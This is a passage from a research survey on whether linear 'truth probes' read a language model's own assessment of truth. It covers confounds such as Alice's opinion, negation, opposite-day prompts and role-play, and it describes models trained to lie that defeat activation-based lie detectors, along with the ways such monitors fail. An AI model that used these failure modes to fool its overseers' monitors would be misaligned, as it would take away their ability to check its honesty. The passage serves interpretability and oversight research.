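The loss is zero, the lowest it can be, and the probe's answer to each question is simply *h*. A second theorem covers probes that are not perfect. Starting from any probe, one can switch its answers on any chosen set of questions, by replacing each probability with 1 minus itself, and the loss stays the same. (This needs a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form favours low probabilities over high ones.)

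Training won't necessarily find such a probe. A real CCS probe is linear, so it can only pick up features that the activations already encode along some direction, and its outputs can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. But the theorems do show that a low loss is no evidence that the probe has found truth. Levinstein and Herrmann had already seen this in *Still no lie detector for language models*, where they trained linear CCS probes on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations. The probes had losses of 0.002 to 0.004 but accuracies of only 53% to 56%, where 50% is the minimum.

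Something other than the loss therefore determines which feature a probe learns. Farquhar and colleagues suspected that probes learn the most prominent feature, meaning the one that accounts for most of the variation in the activations.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with IMDb film reviews, which a model has to classify as positive or negative. Each contrast pair is the same review followed by "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. They then added a meaningless word at the end, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. The main model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with two standard methods that also use no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means here sorts the data into two clusters. They ran each method 50 times from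 different random starting points.

All three methods classified the sentiment of the reviews well on the ordinary prompts, but no better than chance when the prompts included the extra word "Banana" or "Shed". PCA and k-means had instead learned to distinguish the two words. Many of the CCS probes had too, some with 100% accuracy.

The next experiment used a person's opinion, which is more likely than a random word to appear in real data. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies. The review was followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then by "What do you think? I think it is" and a sentiment label. The methods trained without labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. CCS learned her opinion more reliably than it had learned "Banana"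 and "Shed".

The activations still encoded the review's sentiment. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the three directions of greatest variation, they saw two large groups, one for each opinion Alice might hold, and within each group the positive and negative reviews formed subgroups. Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments. Chinchilla thus represented both Alice's stated opinion and the sentiment, and the unsupervised methods found the opinion because it was more prominent. A monitor built with those methods would report a stated opinion even though the same activations contained the information it was meant to find.

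The effect varied with the model. T5-11B behaved like Chinchilla after a single mention of Alice's view. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions, showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated the view in several sentences, and even then some CCS probes found the sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probes may be detecting a repeated word, which is a simpler explanation than reading out an attributed belief. If Alice "thinks it is positive", the text that ends in "positive" contains that word twice, and the text that ends in "negative" contains both words. A probe that only detects whether the two words match would predict Alice's opinion perfectly without representing Alice.

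They ran another experiment to try to rule out such shortcuts. The model had to name the topic of a short text, and worked examples in the prompt showed Alice giving a wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give about companies, though PCA and k-means mostly got the topic right. Alice's answer to the final question was not in the prompt, so simple word matching can't explain the result. But the texts ended with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2", and if Alice always avoids "company", the accurate way to complete that sentence for a company text is with the wrong topic. A probe that tracked whether the sentence is true in the described situation would therefore give the same answers as one that tracked Alice's opinion.

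*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests how a word that appears in both texts of a pair can mislead a method that compares the two. Suppose the model has a direction with the value 1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the value for the "negative" text from the value for the "positive" text then gives +1 for every banana review and −1 for every shed review. These differences average to zero over the dataset, so subtracting the overall average does not remove them, and they meet CCS's criteria for a confident and consistent answer.

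The mechanism suggests a repair. Laurito and colleagues first sort the pairs into clusters by the average of their two vectors, which separates the banana reviews from the shed reviews, and then subtract the averages within each cluster. For Mistral-7B, this gave the following accuracies on the sentiment of the reviews:

| Method | With random words | With Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
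| CCS, averages by cluster | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA, averages by cluster | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

They also found a weaker Alice effect than Farquhar and colleagues had. In Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion made most CCS probes poor detectors of sentiment, but only a few probes learned to predict her opinion instead. The effect was more common in other models, though still less common than in the original study. A stated opinion can therefore disrupt a probe trained without labels, but it is less certain that the probe will usually learn the opinion.

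Clustering removes a distracting feature, but Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate the model's own assessment from a simulated person's. Collin Burns argued that few features would behave as consistently as truth, so researchers could list the candidates and pick out the model's own assessment. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those belief systems can also be coherent. Adding more logical requirements to the loss would not exclude them, though the criterion of use still might.

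### Labelled probes and the word "not"

Training on labels keeps a probe from learning Alice's opinions just because they are prominent, since her opinions are random and would give the wrong answer on half of the training examples. But a probe trained on labels can still learn a confound, as the failures of Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated sentences suggest. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt those probes on LLaMA 30B, trained them on affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on negated statements about science and companies. Five of the six probes scored below chance. Adding several hundred negated statements about companies to the training data helped less than one would expect, and accuracy on negated science statements stayed poor.

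A probe that had learned nothing would score 50%, so these probes, which scored below chance, had probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. One candidate is how closely the words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

Lennart Bürger and colleagues replied in 2024 that models do have a general truth direction, and that earlier probes had mixed it with a second direction that depends on grammatical polarity, that is, on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. In their model, the activation vector of a statement is roughly

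a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Moving from false to true always adds t_G, the general direction. It adds t_P, the polarity-dependent direction, in affirmative statements and subtracts it in negated ones.

To find the two directions, researchers need each fact in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a simple method that starts by computing the difference of means separately for the affirmative statements (t_A) and the negated ones (t_N). The sum t_A + t_N points along t_G, and the difference t_A − t_N points along t_P.

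The equation also predicts when a probe will fail. Since t_A = 2(t_G + t_P) and t_N = 2(t_G − t_P),

t_A · t_N = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

A probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones if the general direction is longer than the polarity-dependent one. If the two are equally long, the probe's accuracy on negated statements drops to chance, and if the polarity-dependent direction is longer, the probe gets them backwards. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B, where they compared the direction that separates true from false city statements with the one that does so for their negations. These directions were opposite in the early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in later layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the same change. At layer 7 the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of the variance related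 to truth and the general one about 0.1, but by the middle layers the general direction explained more.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed probes' failures on negated statements to the models rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The kind of probe made little difference with the more capable models. They concluded that a special probe for polarity is unnecessary when the model is capable enough.

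The two accounts are more compatible than this dispute suggests. If the general direction grows relative to the polarity-dependent one as models improve, ordinary probes will start to work on negations, as they already do in the later layers of one model. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success. Training on both affirmative and negated statements is still an easy precaution. *Social Priors* (2026) used both forms to train on Qwen3-32B, with statements about cities and Spanish words, and the general direction perfectly separated true from false among both affirmative and negated statements. Across 15 models, its median AUROC on 200 other statements was 0.96. But at a threshold that accepted only 1% of false statements as true, it typically recognised just half of the true ones.

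### Other logical forms and other tasks

Bao and colleagues also trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". To judge a pair correctly, a model has to evaluate both halves and combine the results. All the probes did better than chance, but they scored lower on "or" than on "and" for three of the topics.

The same probes also worked on question answering, both on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on trivia. They ranked right exam answers above wrong ones better than probes trained on the exam questions. When Bao and colleagues put five worked examples before the question, the results were nearly the same whether all five were correct or three were wrong. This suggests that the probe was scoring the last answer and not the general reliability of the text, though other kinds of earlier claim do change a probe's scores, as the next section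 shows. Llama-3.1-8B also answered trivia questions many times over, and 55% of its answers were correct. The probe accepted about four in five of these answers, and 64% of the accepted ones were correct.

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on facts about the world also detected whether an answer agreed with a passage in the prompt, and whether a summary agreed with the article it summarised. They count this as further generalisation. But a summary can be faithful to an article that is wrong, so a probe that responds to agreement with the text may be tracking the situation the text describes rather than the model's own assessment of the world. The experiment cannot separate the two, because its passages were ordinary reference and news texts, whose descriptions mostly match the model's assessment.

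### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

All the probes described so far must place every statement somewhere between true and false, but a model will often have learned nothing either way. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) therefore uses three categories. A statement is true to the model if what it learned in training supports the statement strongly enough, and false if it supports the denial strongly enough. Any other statement is "neither". For examples of "neither", the paper uses invented names that no model could have learned anything about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

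The sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning) probe also drops the assumption that the last token holds all the information. It treats a statement as a bag of token vectors with a single label. A first classifier finds the tokens that best distinguish, say, true statements from all others. The method keeps the highest-scoring tokens from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a second classifier on those. It does this separately for true, false and neither, and converts the three scores into probabilities. A final step, conformal prediction, outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a guaranteed frequency, such as 90%. If the set contains two labels, the probe cannot decide between them.

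Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the probes on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Even when given a way to abstain, the two-way probes, including difference of means and the one by Bürger and colleagues, often classified statements about invented places as confidently true or false. sAwMIL made fewer such mistakes and transferred better to new topics. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites along a single line. A low score on a truth direction may therefore mean that the model represents the claim as false, or only that it has nothing to support it, so a monitor may not be able to tell a lie from a guess by that score alone.

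The "neither" category may have its own confound. "Staakess" is an unfamiliar word as well as an unknown place, so the probe may detect unfamiliar words rather than missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation. Real but obscure facts would make a harder test, but they would also expose a problem that the paper raises about earlier probes, which is that the labels come from people and databases, not from the model. "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" counts as true for all 16 models, even though a small one may never have learned what PR-104 is. The guarantee from conformal prediction also applies to these labels, not directly to what the model has learned.

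### What labels can and cannot repair

Labels make a probe much less sensitive to irrelevant wording. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about common misconceptions with three introductions, one of which attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". The accuracy of PCA, which uses no labels, ranged from 0.66 to 0.79 depending on the introduction, while logistic regression with labels scored 0.81 with all three. Labels also show which end of the direction means "true", and they can remove any known confound if the training data include cases where it disagrees with the truth.

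Some confounds remain unidentified, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) looked for them in eight existing probes. One of its tests is a labelled counterpart to the Alice experiment. The prompt tells the model to play a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell it to state that belief. A probe that followed the character's belief would have an AUROC well below 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain statements in the manner of Marks, Tegmark and Bürger scored 0.62, and a version adapted to chat scored 0.79. So the character's belief interfered with these probes but did not determine their output.

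The same two probes followed obedience rather than truth in another test, where the prompt asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The probes scored 0.07 and 0.11, which means that they nearly always ranked the wrong but obedient answer above the correct one. In their training data, the true statements were also the ones a well-behaved assistant would make, so nothing in the data distinguished truth from good behavior.

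Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which the prompt orders the model to answer falsely, and the probe scored 1.0 on both tests. In a harder test, the model played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and the researchers inserted either the true answer or the character's own. The probe's AUROC there was 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the chat probe without the new examples. Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect scores are unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove those confounds. They also found a sign that other confounds remain. On Gemma 4, an older probe scored almost perfectly on all their confound tests but only 0.171 on the role-playing test.

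Labelled examples cannot separate truth from something else that matches it in every case people can label. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot be used to separate "true" from "commonly believed", and Bao and colleagues expect their probes to capture some mixture of the two. The role-playing tests have the same limitation, because von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions on which the default assistant agreed with the accepted answer.

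*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one account of where truth directions come from. It describes a one-layer model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, because identifying which kind of text it was processing helped it predict what came next. If large models learn the same way, an error that appears regularly in otherwise accurate texts should end up on the "true" side.

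Popular misconceptions, such as the one about Sydney, allow a partial test. Labellers can look up the answers, so a dataset of such claims can separate truth from what the public believes, though not from what the best-informed labellers believe. This is the same problem as with the human simulator.

Another approach is to build models whose beliefs researchers have established by other means. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to say the opposite of what they believed, and verified the hidden beliefs from their written reasoning and their behaviour on other tasks. Detectors based on activations had worked on models prompted to lie, and had worked better on more capable models. All of these detectors did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected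 for beliefs that show up in that reasoning.

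## How does a claim made earlier in the conversation change what a truth probe reads?

Researchers usually fit truth probes to standalone statements, but a monitor has to apply them to claims in the middle of a conversation. Evidence from a reliable source should raise a claim's score, but irrelevant text should not change it. In the Alice experiment, a stated opinion influenced which direction an unsupervised method found. This section covers how earlier text moves a statement along a direction that is already fixed.

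Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by pairing premises with hypotheses. One of their datasets, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions and facts that help answer them. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt then gives two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, and labels each "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt ends with the hypothesis, a proposed answer, which the probe scores. The premises support "December" and contradict "June".

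The premise effect is the change in the probe's probability for the hypothesis *h* when the prompt affirms the premise *q*:

PE = p(h; q affirmed) − p(h)

The premise effect should be positive for "December" and negative for "June", and one error score adds up the effects with the wrong sign. Four other error scores test whether the probe's responses are consistent. Each is an unwanted change divided by the premise effect, so a score of 1 means the unwanted change was as large as the effect of the real premise.

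| Score | What the prompt contains | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random letters in place of the premise | Any change from the score with no premise |
| E2 | An unrelated statement in place of the premise | Any change from the score with no premise |
| E3 | The real premise, called incorrect | A change in the same direction as the affirmed premise causes |
| E4 | The real premise, called incorrect | Any difference from the score with the affirmed premise |

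### Face value or the model's own view

E3 and E4 make opposite assumptions about whether a model should accept the prompt's claim that a premise is incorrect. Suppose the prompt calls it incorrect that New York is in the northern hemisphere. E3 assumes that the model accepts this and so loses a reason to answer "December". The probability of "December" should then not rise, and E3 penalises any rise. E4 assumes that the model relies on its learned knowledge, disregards the word "incorrect", and treats the premise as true. The probability should then be the same as when the prompt affirms the premise, and E4 penalises any difference. A probe can score zero on both only if the premise has no effect.

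For one logistic regression probe on Llama2-7b, trained on prompts without premises, the reported averages for supported hypotheses are 0.75 with the premises affirmed and 0.61 with them negated. The average with no premise is 0.50. These figures give

PE = 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25

E3 = (0.61 − 0.50) / 0.25 = 0.44

E4 = (0.75 − 0.61) / 0.25 = 0.56

By this calculation, the model falls midway between treating the premises as the prompt presents them and relying on its own representation of whether they are true. But Schouten and colleagues compute the scores for each item and then average them, which gives 0.28 for E3 and 1.15 for E4. These scores put the probe closer to treating the premises as the prompt presents them. The two calculations probably differ because the 0.50 is an average over both right and wrong answers. A probe that has any success without premises must start above 0.50 on the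 right answers. If it started at 0.60, negated premises would add almost nothing, and the same arithmetic would give 0.07 for E3 and 0.93 for E4.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to strengthen this tendency. Schouten and colleagues tested only one pair of models, two versions of the open model OLMo-7b, and in the later layers the tuned version leaned more towards E4 errors. They suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when those assertions conflict with its own evaluation. This could naturally result from training a model to work with whatever the user provides.

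A low E4 score is harder to interpret. In the other dataset, SNLI, the premise describes a picture that the model cannot see, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis might be that the children are wet. A logistic regression probe on Llama2-13b gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.86 after an affirmed description and 0.82 after a negated one. The model had no way to form its own view about these children, so the small difference can't mean that it relied on one, as the logic of E4 would suggest. The probe's output probably depended on the mention of water much more than on whether the prompt called the description correct. For Llama2-7b, a probe of the same kind even averaged slightly higher after negated descriptions (0.71) than after affirmed ones (0.67).

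### Nonsense moves the probe too

Random letters changed the probe's score, which would not happen if the probe tracked only the truth of the hypothesis. For the EntailmentBank probe in the worked example, E1 was 0.89 and E2 was 0.85, so a line such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" changed the score nearly as much, on average, as a relevant fact did.

These scores ignore the direction of the change, so the nonsense may push some hypotheses up and others down without favouring either. Some of the "unrelated" statements are also related to the question. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one of them is that clouds and dust block visible light. However, this can't explain the effect of random letters. The probabilities that Llama2-7b itself gave to "correct" and "incorrect" were just as easily disturbed (0.96 and 0.90), so the problem is not confined to probes. Training the probe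 on prompts that already contained premises roughly halved E1, to 0.43 at the same layer, and lowered E2 to 0.56.

Schouten and colleagues had thought a model might represent the probability of the hypothesis by itself in one place and its probability given the premise in another. Both would be useful for monitoring, since the difference between them would show how much the conversation had changed the model's estimate. But they found no layer where a probe was both unaffected by the premises and more accurate than chance.

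The same study also tested whether the model uses a premise's position on the truth direction when it evaluates the hypothesis. The experiment shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b, then measured the hypothesis along the same direction. The probe's probability of truth fell by up to about ten percentage points for supported hypotheses and rose for contradicted ones. If the added vector had merely carried over from the premise, it would not have lowered one and raised the other, so this is good evidence that the model draws inferences from what the direction encodes. However, the experiment measured the effect only with the probe, not in the model's answers.

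### Context turns the direction itself

A probe may also misread a statement in context because the context has rotated the direction that separates true from false in the model's activations. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured this rotation in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026). For each statement, they took the difference between the model's activations for a true and a false completion, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without. They then computed the angle between the two differences. The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply towards the middle layers, but never reached zero. It was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when the passage agreed with it. Adding a passage generally moved the activations for true and false completions farther apart.

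So a probe fitted to bare statements points in a somewhat wrong direction once the prompt includes a passage, even if the model's assessment has not changed. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the prompts told the model which answer to defend and Adarsh and colleagues took the activations just before it answered. Their vectors must therefore contain information about the upcoming answer as well as anything the model represents about truth. Earlier text can also have such an effect without making a claim. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct, with no other information, also changes the geometry of truth directions.

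### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whole conversations rather than single premises, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They asked it yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied "Yes" or "No" as its answer, and recorded the activations at that word. Using logistic regression, they found a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones and worked well on new questions.

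They then placed a short exchange before the questions. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model then gives two sample answers, that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The announcement alone made the separation much weaker. After the sample answers, the separation reversed, with wrong answers on the "factual" side. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed.

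Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Guessing would have given an accuracy of about 50%, so Gemma must still have used the right answers in some form to avoid them so reliably. The probe had apparently learned to detect which answer the situation called for, which is the confound that von Klinski and colleagues exposed with their square brackets.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction with opposite-day versions of the questions among the training examples. Factual answers kept the label "factual" even where the prompt called for the opposite answer. A direction that tracked only the answer the prompt called for would fail on those examples.

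Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.3 70B with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Under this prompt, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely separated the two any more (AUROC about 0.55). They did about as badly on answers that the model had changed to suit a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrow training misses it.

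But their labels complicate this conclusion. A true statement under the dishonest prompt counts as a lie, because the user expects falsehoods. A probe that fits those labels has to classify "Paris is in France" as a lie in one context and as honest in another. It tracks whether the speaker does what the listener expects, which matters for detecting lies but differs from whether the claim is true. Lampinen and colleagues chose the opposite labels for a very similar prompt and could fit a probe to those too. The activations seem to contain enough information for either, so which one the probe reads depends on the researchers' labels.

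### Conversations that flip one topic

The refitted direction should have been safe from a change of role, and Lampinen and colleagues tested it on longer conversations. They summarise each test with a margin score. If φ is the probe's score for an answer before it becomes a probability,

margin = Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)]

where the sum runs over the questions. If the factual answer to one question scores 2 and the non-factual one −1, that question adds 3. If a conversation changes the scores to −0.5 and 1.5, it contributes −2. The margin ignores any shift that affects both answers equally, and a negative total means that the probe mostly ranks the wrong answers higher.

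One conversation, taken from earlier research, has a model discuss its own consciousness. In another, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither. The researchers replayed the scripts as though it had, and then asked two kinds of question: general ones, mostly about basic science, and ones about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences, and "no" counts as the factual answer.)

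The margin for general questions stayed roughly where it was. For the questions on the topic it became negative in both conversations. Gemma's answers changed in the same way:

| Questions | Fresh prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

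The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of using another model's words, keeping the user's side as close as possible to the original. The flip appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could read factuality. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, which may mean that the smallest model uses context less in general.

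The flip reversed in some conversations. In one script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the chakra answers much of the way back. Oddly, it also reduced the margin on general facts, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those correctly.

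Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations had. Lampinen and colleagues had the user request a science-fiction story and the model supply it, then asked about the story's subject. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the scores. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares its name with the model under test changed them somewhat more.

CCS, which is trained without labels, did worse than logistic regression here. Out of 100 runs, the researchers kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly on a fresh prompt. After a long conversation, many of these scored below chance even on general questions. Steering was also unreliable. A vector that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" on a fresh prompt made it more likely to answer "no" to chakra questions after the chakra conversation. The same kind of vector worked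 as intended throughout the consciousness conversation, so testing only that conversation would not have revealed the problem.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions. They also read the activations after the answer word, so these readings cannot show what produced the answer.

### Playing Darwin

If playing a role is enough to flip a truth probe's reading, the probe should score Victorian science as true when a model plays Charles Darwin. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this in June 2026 with 15 characters, of whom ten were historical people and five were types such as a Renaissance advisor. For each character, the researchers collected falsehoods the character would have believed and falsehoods on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that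 "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Because both kinds of statement are known today to be false, any difference in their probe scores should come from the character's opinions.

With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified as the character every time. The prompt lowered the probe's scores for both true and false statements, which the researchers attributed to a general offset. But scores fell by only 0.91 for falsehoods the character believed, compared with 1.88 for other falsehoods. The character's opinions therefore had some influence on the truth direction, but not enough to move the believed falsehoods into the region of true statements.

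The researchers also trained models to be the characters, in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. The other, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model towards answers that fit the description and away from the model's usual answers, then trains it on self-descriptions written in character. For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice makes a model behave badly in general.

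They rescaled the probe so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a falsehood, and then either challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on the falsehood. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
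| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The figures for emergent misalignment come from different falsehoods, and the rise in the last row is for denials of atrocities and praise for those who committed them.)

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model talked like Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's mistakes when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended 65% of the claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. The model seems to have been performing the character while mostly keeping its own assessment of what is true. The other two kinds of training appear to have changed that assessment more. Open Character Training also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often.

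The probe's score for a statement partly predicted whether a model would defend it. Models with ordinary fine-tuning defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it held for 14 of the 15 characters.

The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods the character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. The model may therefore represent "Darwin would agree" separately from "this is true". But the believed falsehoods are mostly superseded theories and popular errors, while many of the rejected ones are invented history or plain mistakes, so the probe could be separating kinds of statement rather than detecting anyone's opinion.

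### Did the model's assessment change?

The flips in Gemma are hard to explain as changes in the model's own assessment. Context can legitimately change that assessment, and the experiment with pushed premises suggests that assessments of earlier claims affect later ones. But the chakra conversation contained no good evidence about chakras. The argument between two copies is even harder to explain this way, because the scores swung back whenever the speaker changed. A model that was weighing the arguments might waver, but it would have no reason to agree with the current speaker every time.

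Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give independent evidence that a model can go along with a claim while representing it as false. They used the Jacobian lens instead of a truth probe. The lens translates a middle layer's activations into the words those activations make more likely later on. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". When the prompt for Qwen3-8B stated a false fact, the count averaged 0.534 just after the fact, versus 0.007 after a true one. When the model then acted on the false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source.

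Sutradhar and Roger removed this signal by fine-tuning the model on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by a statement of its fact inside a special tag. The model then treated new false facts in the tag much like true ones, with counts of 0.013 and 0.010 respectively. It also stood by the false facts through two rounds of objections in 47% of conversations, up from 0.6%. This looks more like a changed assessment than anything in the replayed conversations does. But a missing "wrong" could also mean that the model has stopped checking what is in the tag, and within this trained model, the count did not predict which facts the model would stand by. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" only to mean that the model behaves as if it believed.

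Lampinen and colleagues prefer a second interpretation, that Gemma's representations follow the role it is playing. This explains the argument between copies, and why another model's script worked as well as Gemma's own words. It also seems to explain the stories, since narrating a tale about life inside the Sun is not claiming that anyone lives there. But the stories are weaker evidence than they look, because a user who asks about the Sun after a story ends is presumably asking about the real one, and the model may simply have interpreted the question that way. And when a model has been speaking as a conscious being, "Do you experience qualia?" may be a question about that character. "Yes" would then be true in the described situation, and the probe would be correct to score it as true.

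The Darwin experiments seem to contradict the second reading, because there a role barely moved the probe. The reason may be that the two studies induced roles differently. Darwin's prompt gave the model an identity and left it to infer the opinions, whereas the chakra script had the model make claims about the same things as the questions. If so, the probe in Gemma responds more to what the speaker has already claimed on a topic than to who the speaker is. The placement of the statement doesn't explain the difference, since the Darwin researchers scored it in the user's turn but got much the same results when they put it in the model's. The studies also used different models and probes, however, so this explanation remains a guess.

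The remaining possibility is that the direction never represented truth. This is clearly correct for the first opposite-day probe, since the direction reversed while the model could still tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect of random letters also supports this explanation. If Ravfogel and colleagues' account of truth directions is right, a falsehood in the text should lead a model to expect more falsehoods. But that should affect every topic, and in Gemma the probe's readings on general facts held steady.

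The refitted probe is a harder case, because its training excluded the simplest alternative. The probe could still be tracking whether a statement agrees with what the speaker has said about the topic. No training example contained earlier claims about the topic of its question, so this feature never conflicted with the labels. A probe that tracked it would flip on the topic, stay stable on general facts, swing during the argument and change little in response to stories. If this is the explanation, the second and third readings are both partly right, because Gemma represents the position of the speaker it is playing, and the probe picks that up instead of the model's own assessment.

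The flips therefore show only that one direction no longer tracked the facts about chakras. Gemma might still have represented those facts, with another direction separating right answers from wrong ones at the end of the conversation, just as the activations in the Alice experiment still contained the sentiment of the review. To find out, researchers would have to train a probe on other conversations in which a model's own replies had led it to assert something false, using the facts as labels, and then test it on this one.

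## Does a model keep track of the situation described, and of who said or believes what?

When Gemma affirmed that it experienced qualia, it may have been giving a correct answer about the character it was playing. To test explanations like this one, researchers need to read from the activations what situation the text describes and who holds which claim, as well as whether the model represents a claim as true or false.

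In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied two early language models, BART and T5, on texts in which things change. Some texts list the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Others come from text-based games, where picking up a key can leave a chest empty even though no sentence mentions it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to recover each object's final state from the activations at the words that refer to it.

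With T5, the probe had every fact right for 75.5% of the beakers. This is a modest gain over assuming that no beaker ever changes, which gets 62.7% right, and over a probe on an untrained network, which gets 64.9%. On the harder test of recovering complete situations, the probe got 14.3% right in the beaker texts and 53.8% in the games, compared with 0.4% and 11.3% for the untrained network.

Li and colleagues also edited T5's representation of the beakers. They took one text that describes draining the first beaker and another that describes draining the second, then replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description in the first text with those from the other text. Neither text left both beakers empty, but 75.4% of the instructions that T5 generated after the edit were compatible with two empty beakers, compared with 38% and 29% for the unedited texts. T5's activations therefore held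 a rough model of the described situation, which T5 used to write the next instruction.

### From words to propositions

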